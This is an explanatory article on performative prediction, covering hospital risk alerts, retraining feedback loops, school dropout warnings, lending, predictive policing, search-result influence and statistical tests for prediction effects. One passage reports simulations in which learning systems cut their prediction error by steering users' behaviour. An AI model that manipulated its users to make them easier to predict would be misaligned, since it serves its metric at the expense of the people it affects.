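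The ward with a 30% threshold has an optimal model but no stable one. The model with the lowest squared error predicts exactly 30% for the high-scoring patients, the lowest prediction that still triggers alerts. Only 25% of them deteriorate, so the model overstates their risk, but any other prediction would give a larger error. If the hospital retrained this model once, it would predict 25% and the alerts would stop.

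The bound covers only prediction error, and a more accurate model can leave patients worse off. In the earlier variation, the chance that staff treat a patient equals the risk the model reports, and treatment halves a 40% risk. With retraining, the reported risk goes from 40% to 32% to 33.6% and soon settles at 33.3%. The table compares the stable model with three others for 200 patients.

| Risk the model reports | Patients treated | Deteriorations | Average squared error |
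|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (stable) | 67 | 67 | 0.2222 |
| 35.7% (optimum) | 71 | 66 | 0.2214 |
| 40% (risk without treatment) | 80 | 64 | 0.2240 |
| 100% | 200 | 40 | 0.8000 |

Retraining makes the model more accurate, but about three more patients deteriorate than would have with the original model. Reporting a risk of 100% would prevent the most deteriorations, but it would mislead the staff, who would soon notice. The hospital would do better to report the true risk without treatment and tell staff to treat more of these patients.

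In other cases the most accurate model is the most harmful one. Of the 100 comatose patients with a poor prognosis described earlier, 5 would wake if treatment continued. If a model predicts a 100% chance of death for each patient and doctors withdraw treatment from everyone, all 100 die and the model's error is zero. The model is therefore stable and optimal. If a model predicted 95% and doctors continued treatment, its average squared error would be 0.0475, and 5 more patients would live.

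Perdomo and colleagues see retraining as a natural way to reach an equilibrium, whereas Liley and colleagues consider the equilibrium undesirable. Much of this disagreement is about what the prediction is for. A stable model forecasts outcomes under current care, which suits a manager planning beds but not a doctor deciding whom to treat. On the ward with a threshold of 25% or lower, the stable model predicts a 25% risk for patients whose untreated risk is 40%. If nurses had time to treat only one group, they might choose patients whose predicted and untreated risks are both 30% and leave the sicker group without care.

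### False positives that become true

Three research groups have simulated retraining using real patient records. Their results differ partly because the groups made different assumptions about how clinicians respond to a prediction.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied predictions that confirm themselves. They used 31,269 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients in these stays died. In their simulation, a model predicts death, and a clinician who trusts it gives palliative care instead of treatment. A patient whom the model wrongly flagged then dies, so the prediction looks correct in the records. The researchers changed these patients' outcomes from survival to death, updated the model on the changed data, and repeated the process. After each update, they reset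 the alert threshold so that the model again flagged 20% of recorded survivors.

When clinicians always followed the model, the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, grew with each update. Resetting the threshold doesn't prevent this. Suppose 900 patients would survive with treatment and the model flags 180 of them, or 20%. If all 180 die, the records contain only 720 survivors. A new threshold that flags 20% of those survivors would flag 144 more patients in the next similar group, for a total of 324 out of 900, or 36%. The next round would raise the rate to 48.8%. The rate grew more slowly in the study because the threshold was set on all the data so far, including the original training data.

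For logistic regression models, the AUROC hardly changed while the false positive rate rose. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but the threshold moved down the ranking, so the model flagged more and more people who would have survived. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would miss the rise in false positives.

The best way to update a model depended on why the data had changed. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) did better with yearly updates than with none when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. When there was feedback, refitting on the past year alone, which earlier research had recommended for adapting to new record systems, was among the worst methods. Refitting on all the data, including the original training set, was among the best, because cases from before launch still had correct outcomes.

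In another simulation, clinicians relied on the model less as its false positive rate rose. This slowed the growth with XGBoost but not with a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose so much that its errors on the original data fell, so clinicians trusted it more.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. Its central assumption is extreme: a patient always dies if the model wrongly flags them and the clinician follows the prediction. This may be plausible for withdrawal of life support, but an alert that brings a nurse to the bedside rarely causes death. The simulation is better evidence of how errors can accumulate than of how fast they accumulate in hospitals.

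### Successful treatment as training data

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, mainly studied the opposite case, in which predictions lead to treatment that works. Their preprint, later published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* (2023), uses records of about 130,000 critical care admissions from MIMIC-IV and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They call the fraction of events that staff prevent among alerted patients the effective intervention rate (37.5% on the ward), and they varied it from 5% to 75%. Whenever a simulated treatment worked, they changed the recorded outcome from an event to no event.

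The published study tested three scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the losses relative to the original figures.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A model predicts death, and the hospital retrains it on data it has influenced | 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining |
| A new model | A model of acute kidney injury is in use, and developers then build a model of death | 8% to 15% of specificity |
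| Two models at once | Models of kidney injury and of death both guide care for the same patients | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

In the retraining scenario, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it. After each update they reset the threshold to a sensitivity of 90%, so any loss of performance appeared mainly as extra false alarms. The preprint reports that most of the loss came in the first two or three updates. Retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the ward's model does when it learns a risk of 25% instead of 40%.

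In the preprint, even the smallest effect caused a surprisingly large loss of performance. When staff prevented only 5% of the events that the model caught, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. Averaged over all the updates, specificity fell by 20% when staff prevented 5% of these events and by 31% when they prevented 50%, so a tenfold increase in the prevention rate made the loss only about half as large again.

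One likely reason is that the main results also assume neglect, meaning that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly clears die because staff pay them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them and clears 540 of the 900 survivors. Preventing 5% of the flagged deaths removes four or five deaths from the records, while neglect adds about five among patients with low scores. The threshold then has to fall a long way to catch 90% of recorded deaths again, so many healthy patients trigger alerts. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, but at low intervention rates neglect could account for much of the loss.

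The scenario with a new model shows that the problem can arise even if a hospital leaves the old model unchanged. Kidney injury often precedes death, so preventing an injury may also prevent a death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the preprint's training data for the new model, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. If the kidney model prevented half the injuries it caught, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records. The patients still had the laboratory results of people at high risk of dying, so the link between such results and death became less clear in the training data. The new model tended to overestimate risk compared with one built on unaltered records. Its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

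The two-model scenario involves no retraining. If staff act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and Vaid and colleagues count the other model's earlier prediction as invalid. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that are both valid and correct. When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, it hardly changed. At 75%, it fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. Part of this fall comes from the definition, since treating one condition doesn't always make a prediction about another wrong. Scoring patients again after each treatment would avoid most of the fall, although new measurements cost money.

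In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior researchers, compares predictive models to other medical tools that need regular maintenance and warns against concluding that the models are unreliable. Akhil Vaid, who led the study, recommends that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected.

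### Leaving out the affected patients

A hospital that records which patients the model affected could leave them out when it retrains. Adam and colleagues tried several versions of this. Dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as the ideal of dropping only those with a wrong outcome. Dropping some recorded deaths at random worked nearly as well, but dropping the recorded deaths with the lowest scores did worse. The simplest method may not work as well on other data, because in this dataset it improved the AUROC even without feedback.

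Vaid and colleagues had less success. In the retraining scenario, they removed the patients whose care a prediction had changed, which restored most of the area under the precision–recall curve but not the lost specificity. They also tried adding an input that recorded whether staff had acted on a prediction, but the models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

If the hospital in the ward example drops all 200 flagged patients every month, the new data contain no high-scoring patients. The model keeps its original estimate of 40%, which is correct as long as nothing else changes. But if a milder infection lowers the untreated risk to 25%, the model will still estimate 40%. If the hospital drops only the flagged patients who stayed well, because treatment may have saved them, the 50 who remain all deteriorated. Pooled with the 200 patients from before launch, they give an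 estimate of 130 out of 250, or 52%. This method replaces an underestimate with an overestimate, although the model may still rank patients correctly.

Neither method gives the hospital fresh data on high-scoring patients whom the model didn't affect. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, propose collecting this data from a holdout group of patients whose care the score doesn't guide.

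### Evidence from a working hospital

All the losses above come from simulations, in which the researchers chose how often staff respond and how well treatment works. The closest evidence from a live system is a poster about CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. To find out whether the hospital could safely retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, reviewed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed the clinicians who received them, and checked the patients' charts for what staff did next. Clinicians disagreed with 34 alerts, and those who agreed with an alert were more likely to act on it.

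The researchers then simulated retraining with realistic settings based on these observations. Of the effective intervention rates they tried, 10% came closest to what they had observed. Any single retraining lowered the AUROC by less than 2 percentage points, but the losses added up over repeated updates. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger fall, of 8 points, at a rate of 5%. The comparison is rough because the patients, outcomes and models differ, but it suggests that the Toronto hospital could retrain once without much harm and should be wary of doing so routinely.

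A hundred alerts give only a rough estimate of how often an alert prevents a deterioration, and a patient's chart can't show what would have happened without the alert. The poster also covers a single hospital and doesn't describe how a model performed after it was actually retrained. No hospital appears to have published such a test, which would require it to retrain a model on data the model had influenced, deploy the new version, and measure its accuracy against outcomes that the alerts hadn't altered.

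In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warned that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers take steps to prevent it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe newer versions of performative prediction in which the data depend on earlier models as well as the current one. These could cover nurses who respond less each time they see the alerts stop and start. Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that a developer who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can retrain as often as necessary on simulated data before deploying anything. A hospital would need to know how staff respond to each alert and how much the treatment helps, which its records usually don't show.

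## What has been measured outside medicine?

Lending and policing are standard examples of fields where predictions change outcomes, but papers on them often assume how strongly people respond to a prediction instead of measuring it, as the retraining simulations did. Researchers have measured the response in schools and in online search, with very different results. The order of search results strongly affects what people click, whereas a dropout warning that Wisconsin used for a decade may not have changed how many pupils graduated.

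### A dropout warning in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year it estimated every middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time and labeled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The department advised schools to help high-risk pupils first. If that help worked, the warnings would be self-negating, like the ward's alerts.

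*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The labels separated pupils well, with nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduating on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils.

To test whether the labels had any effect, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, as one of the hospital studies described earlier did at its alert threshold. The system added a margin of error, about 0.03 for most pupils, to each pupil's estimated chance of graduating and gave a high-risk label if the sum was below 0.785. Among 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of this cut-off, the high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Moving pupils from low to moderate risk had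 an estimated effect of 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1) among 2,746 pupils.

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is roughly equal to the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But too few pupils have scores near the cut-off for the study to reliably detect an effect of that size. If the true effect were 4.8 points, the result would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time. The estimate is weak evidence that the label helped, and it doesn't show that the label was useless.

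The same uncertainty affects the system's measured accuracy. About 30% of pupils labeled high-risk didn't graduate on time (the label's positive predictive value). If the label affected all of these pupils as it did those at the cut-off, between 28% and 42% would have failed to graduate on time without it.

The system's scores were also too pessimistic. White pupils with a score of about 0.35, for example, graduated about 80% of the time. It seems more likely that the model was badly calibrated to begin with than that schools caused the gap by helping the pupils it flagged. The gap is 45 points, and even the top of the confidence interval for the effect at the cut-off is under 12, although pupils with very low scores may get more help than those near the cut-off.

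Even a precise estimate of zero would have been hard to interpret. About a third of districts didn't log in to see the scores in a typical year, and the main analysis leaves them out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the department gave schools no instructions on how to act on a score and kept no systematic record of what they did. A label may have had little effect because schools did nothing different, or because what they did differently didn't work. Schools may also have helped moderate-risk pupils just as much, which would hide a real benefit at the cut-off.

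Two randomized trials of other warning systems assigned whole schools to use one or not. The first covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. According to Perdomo and colleagues, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year but did no better on other outcomes, such as suspensions. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system in this trial also reduced course failure. The second trial covered 41 schools over two years and had similar results. Both trials were too short to follow most pupils to graduation.

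The Wisconsin researchers also question whether schools need individual predictions. They trained one model only on facts about schools and districts, such as median income, and another that also used facts about each pupil, such as test scores. Among the 11% of pupils each model ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time for the first model and 61% for the second. If help adds 5 percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, it does equal good in either group, and the simpler model is enough. But if help instead prevents a sixth of the failures to graduate, it adds 6.5 points in the second model's group and 5.3 in the first's.

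Public employment services face a similar question when they offer training to new job-seekers whom a profiling model scores as likely to stay unemployed for a long time. Training that works makes the prediction self-negating, but people on a six-month course may stop applying for jobs. The same course could therefore confirm a prediction about the next six months and undo one about the next three years. A service that offered training only above a fixed score could estimate the effect of training at the cut-off, as in Wisconsin. Researchers have applied generalization bounds, which are upper limits on a model's error on new data, to German job-seeker records, but these bounds don't estimate the effect of training.

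### Interest rates and default

Kehrenberg et al. and Fybish and Susnjak both illustrate the theory with the bank described earlier, whose higher interest rates help cause the defaults it predicts. The example is plausible, but its importance depends on how much a higher rate raises the risk of default.

Suppose a group of borrowers would default 16% of the time at the standard rate, and that for each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank charges extra interest that raises the actual risk by 0.2 points. A prediction of 20% then comes true, because 16 + 0.2 × 20 = 20. The forecast matches the bank's records, so retraining leaves it unchanged, although a fifth of the defaults result from the higher rate. If each point of predicted risk added only 0.02 points, the stable prediction would be 16.3% and the problem would hardly matter.

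Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might avoid the problem by predicting the risk of default at each interest rate. Data from past loans may not be enough for this, because banks charge high rates mainly to people they already consider risky. High rates would then seem to increase defaults more than they do, much as blood-pressure medication seemed to raise the risk of heart disease in the New Zealand model. A bank could get better data by varying its rates at random within a small range.

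Other researchers fill the gap with an economic model of how people respond. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) mentions lending as motivation, but its main example is an employer who hires applicants with test scores above a threshold. Suppose the job pays 10,000 dollars, and 80% of skilled applicants and 30% of unskilled ones pass the test. Learning the skill then raises an applicant's expected pay by 5,000 dollars, so anyone who can learn it for less will. If the employer raises the threshold and the pass rates fall to 50% and 10%, the gain drops to 4,000 dollars and fewer people learn the skill.

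The employer could try several thresholds, record the share of skilled applicants each time, and use the results to estimate how the cost of learning varies between workers. It could then predict the effect of a threshold it had never used. The method is more useful than simply assuming how people react, because it can estimate the distribution map. But it assumes that changing the threshold affects the data only by changing what people choose to do, so its predictions would be wrong if, for example, applicants also learned to take the test better.

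### Crime records that follow the patrols

A police forecast can change crime records without changing how much crime occurs. Patrols discover offences where the force sends them, and their records feed into the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate, and shows the effect in experiments with the model.

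In a simple example, a police force divides its patrols between two districts. A patrol finds on average 1.1 offences a month in district A and 1.0 in district B, and each month the force allocates patrols in proportion to the offences found the month before. If it starts with an even split, 76% of patrols are in A after a year and 91% after two, although A has only 10% more crime. The forecast also seems to get more accurate because, as with the sepsis alerts, the records depend on where someone looked, and almost all the recorded offences are where it predicted.

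Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the patrols go. Suppose residents also report 11 offences a month in A and 10 in B. The share of patrols in A then settles at 53.6%, close to A's 52.4% share of all crime. With a tenth as many reports, it settles at 63%. Ensign and colleagues likewise find that reports reduce the runaway effect but can't remove it on their own. They show how to adjust the forecast's input data so that the model learns the true crime rates. In this example, dividing the offences patrols found in each district by the number of patrols there gives 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B every month.

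The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who found that PredPol, a popular commercial forecasting system, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. The chapter warns that new arrests there become further training data. Knowing where a forecast sends police doesn't show how much the extra patrols inflate crime records. To measure that in a real city, researchers would need an independent count of crime, such as a victim survey, or randomly assigned patrols. They would also have to account for deterrence, because if patrols prevent some crime, the forecast is partly self-negating and the fall in crime could hide the rise in recording.

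### How far can a search engine move clicks?

Online platforms can measure their own influence more easily, because they can change what people see and record the response within seconds. In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner propose a measure of how much a platform can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. Let a₀ be what the platform does now, let a be an alternative, and let z(u, a) be the outcome for person u under that alternative. For n people, the performative power P is

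P = the largest value, over all a, of (1/n) × Σ E|z(u, a₀) − z(u, a)|

Performative power is the largest average change in outcome per person that any of the alternatives would cause. On the ward, switching off the alerts would lead to 30 more deteriorations among 1,000 patients, so the hospital's performative power over deterioration is at least 0.03. The result depends on which alternatives, people and outcomes the investigator includes, so a single platform has many values.

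The original paper applied the measure to an older study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase over the second position's rate of 0.023. The study was observational, so it inferred this effect from existing data.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran a randomized experiment using a Chrome extension they wrote, which changed the layout of Google and Bing results before the page appeared. For each search, the extension randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. It never added anything and kept the same layout when someone repeated a search. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed unreliable data and each person's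 first four days.

| Change to the Google page | Share of clicks that the first result loses |
|---|---|
| Moves down one place | 44% (from 43% of clicks to 24%) |
| Moves down two places | 63% |
| Shopping box appears | 23% |
| Shopping box and advertisements appear | 44% |
| Shopping box appears and result moves down one place | 53% |
| Shopping box and advertisements appear and result moves down one place | 66% |

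The last four rows cover only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total. In all of them, the experiment hid elements that Google had included.

These figures are direct evidence of outcome performativity, because the chance of a click on the same page for the same search changes with the page's rank. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so any of the orders tested would look right if judged by clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Google's order still had some merit, because its first result got more clicks at the top than its second or third did when the extension moved them there.

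The main doubt is whether 85 people the researchers recruited personally or by email behave like search users in general. The thousands of clicks are also not independent, because each person made several hundred. The European Commission's case against Google gives some reassurance, because it included an estimate of a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places. The result for Bing is much less certain, since it is based on about 600 searches. The experiment also measures the effect of occasional changes that participants didn't notice. If a search engine always put worse results first, people might learn to look further down the page or switch to another engine.

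The Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. To show how their measurements could inform such a case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the first two results, and that Google can redirect 53% of those visits. Multiplying the three gives about 30%. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision. The 70% and 53% are assumptions, though the 53% is below the 66% from the experiment, shown in the table.

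### Why the most accurate model may steer people

A platform with this much influence can reduce its prediction errors in two ways. Let R(θ, φ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that results from deploying model φ. If φ is the model now in use, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = R(θ, φ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(θ, φ)]

A new model's error after deployment has two parts. The first, called learning, is its error on current data, which ordinary training reduces. The second, called steering, is the change in error that comes from deploying the model and so changing the data. The performative optimum minimises the sum, so a model can be optimal even if it fits current behaviour badly, provided that it makes future behaviour easier to predict.

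In the coin example from the discussion of retraining, replacing the stable model with the optimum raises the error on current data by 0.0069. The new forecast's effect on the coin lowers the error by 0.0111, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

The same calculation is more troubling when the outcome is someone's choice. Suppose a video platform predicts whether each person in a group will watch a comedy, and half of them would. The best forecast is 50%, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the platform could raise the share who watch to 90% by showing them comedies, the error would fall to 0.09. If it could lower the share to 2% by discouraging them from watching, the error would fall to 0.02. Both changes reduce the error, whether or not they benefit the viewers.

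Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this gain, because it treats the latest data as fixed. The incentive appears when a system compares models on the data that each one produces. In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike drew attention to this and used the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. In simplified simulations, including one of content recommendation, they added meta-learning, an outer loop that adjusts how a model learns according to how well it performs later. Some systems then improved their performance by changing their users, without being instructed to.

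These simulations show how the incentive can arise, but not how often it does on real platforms. A company can create the same incentive without meta-learning by testing two models on separate groups of live users for several months and keeping the one with the lower error. That model may have had lower error because it modeled its users' behavior more accurately or because it made them more predictable. The company could check by testing both models on a third group of users who had seen neither.

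## How can one test whether predictions influence outcomes?

The search experiment could measure Google's influence on clicks because the browser extension changed the order of results at random. Most organisations have only the records of a model already in use, and they usually can't tell from these whether its predictions changed anything. To find out, they have to vary the predictions for reasons unrelated to the cases, or find places where the predictions already vary in that way.

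### Why past records leave the question open

On the ward, alerts prevent deterioration, yet 25% of patients with an alert deteriorate, compared with 2.5% of the others, so comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that alerts cause deterioration. If the alerts had no effect, the difference would be even larger, at 40% against 2.5%. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, warn that such comparisons will often find an influence where none exists, because a good classifier sorts cases into groups that already differed.

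An analyst would do better to compare patients who have the same inputs but different predictions, but a deterministic model, which always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, produces none. What the analyst wants to know is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

M is the average outcome for cases with inputs x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, rather than a prediction the model happened to make. For the ward's high-scoring patients, M is 40% without an alert and 25% with one, but the records contain only the 25% figure.

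Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, data from a deterministic model can't identify M, the function from inputs and predictions to outcomes. Because the inputs determine the prediction, a function of the inputs alone can fit any amount of such data as well as M does.

In the coin example from the discussion of retraining, the chance of heads depends on the input X, with strength μ, and on the forecast, with strength ε. Suppose the model always gives the stable forecast of 75% when X is 1, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. From these records, one can infer only that μ + 0.25ε = 0.25, which many pairs of values satisfy.

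| Effect of the input (μ) | Effect of the forecast (ε) | Heads when the forecast is 75% | Heads if the forecast were 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 75% | 72% |
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 60% |

The forecast has no influence in the first row and completely determines the result in the last. Issuing a forecast of 60% for a while would distinguish the two cases, provided nothing else about the coin changed.

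### Predicting from predictions

If a bank or hospital records its model's predictions, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend, it can train a second model to predict the outcome from both the inputs and the recorded prediction. If the second model correctly learns how the outcome depends on both, the bank or hospital can evaluate a new model before deploying it, by feeding the second model the predictions that the new model would make. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this method "predicting from predictions" and identify three situations in which it can work.

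The most dependable test uses randomness in the original predictions. If the ward withheld the alert from a few high-scoring patients at random, the second model could learn both the 40% and the 25%. It could then estimate what would happen to these patients under any new model, with or without an alert. It still couldn't estimate the effect of alerts for low-scoring patients, because none of them received one. In general, the method works for a new model only if, for every input, the old model had some chance of making the new model's prediction. Some organisations already add random noise to published predictions to protect privacy, and that noise would be enough.

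The method can also work if the original model is more complicated than the direct relation between inputs and outcome. Suppose the prediction is x² + x, and the outcome is 2x plus half the prediction. The recorded outcome is then 2.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of x is linear can attribute the whole x² term to the prediction and correctly estimate the prediction's effect as 0.5. But if x also had a direct effect of 0.3x², the recorded outcome would contain 0.8x², and an analyst who still assumed a linear direct effect would estimate the prediction's effect as 0.8, with no way to detect the mistake from the records.

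Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reasonably argue that there is no reason to expect the two relations to resemble each other. In medicine, though, developers often choose a complicated model because they believe the relation between vital signs and risk is complicated, which makes it hard to argue afterwards that the direct relation is simple.

In the last situation, the prediction takes only a few values, such as alert or no alert, while the inputs vary smoothly. A jump in outcomes at the alert threshold then shows how alerts affect patients near it, as in the regression discontinuity studies described earlier. This estimate applies to all patients only if alerts affect every patient equally.

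Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on American census data on income, to which they added a simulated effect of predictions on outcomes. They trained a second model on the inputs and the original model's recorded predictions. When the original model was deterministic and linear, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, including the part that came from the inputs. Once a new model replaced the original, the second model made larger errors than one that ignored predictions. With a little random noise, a more complicated original model or rounded predictions, the second model's errors fell to about the level of a model trained directly on the new data. These results agree with the mathematics, but the researchers designed the experiments to satisfy its assumptions, so they don't show how often real data satisfy them.

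Even with the right conditions, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise changing a model in small steps. They also leave out cases in which one person's prediction affects someone else, such as route recommendations for drivers. Sending one random driver down a side road shows how fast the road is today, but it gives little information about how fast it will be when the app sends everyone there.

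### CheckerBoard: flipping the predictions

If an organisation can't tell from its records whether predictions influence outcomes, it can control the predictions for a while. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. The method divides the range of one input, such as income, into bands. It predicts 1 for every case in one band, 0 for every case in the next, and so on. After a set number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the 1s and 0s.

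The standard set-up uses 100 trials of 1,000 cases each, or 100,000 cases in total. For each trial, the method calculates how much each class's relative density changed between the first 100 cases and the last 100. It then uses a Mann–Whitney U test, which is rank-based, to check whether the changes that followed correct predictions differ from those that followed incorrect ones. The method reports an influence if the p-value is below 0.01.

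Suppose a bank approves applicants in one income band and refuses those in another, then repeatedly swaps the two decisions. If approvals attract similar people, whichever band is approved should grow. An ordinary trend, such as a general rise in incomes, should not reverse with each swap. The method therefore separates drift that the predictions cause from drift that would have happened anyway, which ordinary drift detectors can't do.

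The method looks for feedback in which a prediction makes similar cases more or less common later. On the hospital ward, an alert changes what happens to the patient who triggered it but may not change who arrives next. If a CheckerBoard pattern assigned the alerts, treatment would lower the event rate among alerted patients from the start of each trial. The rate would be the same in the first 100 cases as in the last 100, so the method would detect no change. A hospital that used the method to test for outcome performativity could wrongly conclude that its alerts have no effect.

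Gower-Winter and colleagues evaluated the method only on data with simulated feedback. It detected feedback more often when the feedback was stronger and the trials longer. When they added feedback to real water quality and loan approval records, it detected all but the weakest effects almost every time. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent.

In runs without feedback, the method still reported feedback in up to 20% of cases. The paper describes this rate as low, but a threshold of 0.01 should produce false detections in about 1% of tests. An organisation would need to check the false detection rate on its own data before relying on a positive result.

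They also ran a standard detector that tracks a model's errors. It missed the feedback in every scenario because these self-fulfilling loops didn't raise the error rate and sometimes lowered it. This is the weakness of one-sided detectors described earlier. CheckerBoard avoids this weakness, but it must deliberately misclassify some cases.

### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl's later method, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), tests directly for the ward's kind of influence. For each case, it ignores the inputs and predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone acts on that prediction as usual and records the outcome. The method then counts the cases with each combination of prediction and outcome, and uses a chi-squared test to measure how far these counts differ from those expected if the predictions had no effect. Because predictions are assigned at random,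 the two groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the predictions.

The test works like a randomized trial in which randomly assigned predictions are the treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl stress that an organisation can run it while still collecting training data, before any model exists. However, the people who receive random predictions are affected as if the organisation had deployed a model with no predictive skill.

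Their main practical contribution is a formula for the number of cases. Let α₀ be the rate of the outcome after a prediction of 0 and α₁ the rate after a prediction of 1. If each group has N cases, the test statistic calculated from the expected counts is

χ² = 2N(α₀ − α₁)² / [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²]

The result is significant at the 5% level when χ² exceeds 3.841. Setting the expression equal to 3.841 and solving for N gives

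N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

For the ward's high-scoring patients, the rates are 0.40 without an alert and 0.25 with one. They sum to 0.65, so the fraction is (1.3 − 0.4225) / (2 × 0.15²) = 0.8775 / 0.045 = 19.5, which gives an N of about 75 patients per group. For rates of 0.10 and 0.09, N is about 6,600 per group.

These numbers are too small for a reliable test. The formula chooses N so that the expected counts give a test statistic that only just reaches the critical value. Actual counts vary around the expected ones, so the statistic falls below the critical value about half the time. A hospital that tested 75 patients per group would therefore miss a real fall from 40% to 25% about half the time. Researchers usually plan for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, which takes about twice as many cases. The table gives both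 sample sizes for the ward, the smaller difference above, and the falls in deaths in two of the hospital studies described earlier.

| Outcome rates to compare | N from the formula (about 50% power) | N for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 25% (the ward) | 75 | 150 |
| 23.1% and 18.6% (deaths, New Jersey hospitals) | 630 | 1,300 |
| 4.3% and 3.6% (deaths, electrocardiogram alerts) | 5,950 | 12,200 |
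| 10% and 9% | 6,600 | 13,500 |

The ward sees 200 high-scoring patients a month and could finish a test in about six weeks. Detecting an effect on deaths as small as the one in the electrocardiogram trial would take about 24,000 patients in total, 50% more than that trial included.

### Effects too small to find

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for the set of possible effects that are too small to detect with a given sample size. Suppose the ward can enroll 100 patients per group, and 40% deteriorate without an alert. By the formula, the region covers deterioration rates with an alert between about 27% and 54%. Even if the alerts prevented a quarter of the deteriorations, or caused a quarter more, the hospital would probably find no significant difference. With 1,000 patients per group, the region shrinks to between about 36% and 44%. The test would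 detect an effect exactly on the edge of the region half the time, so the edges are not sharp.

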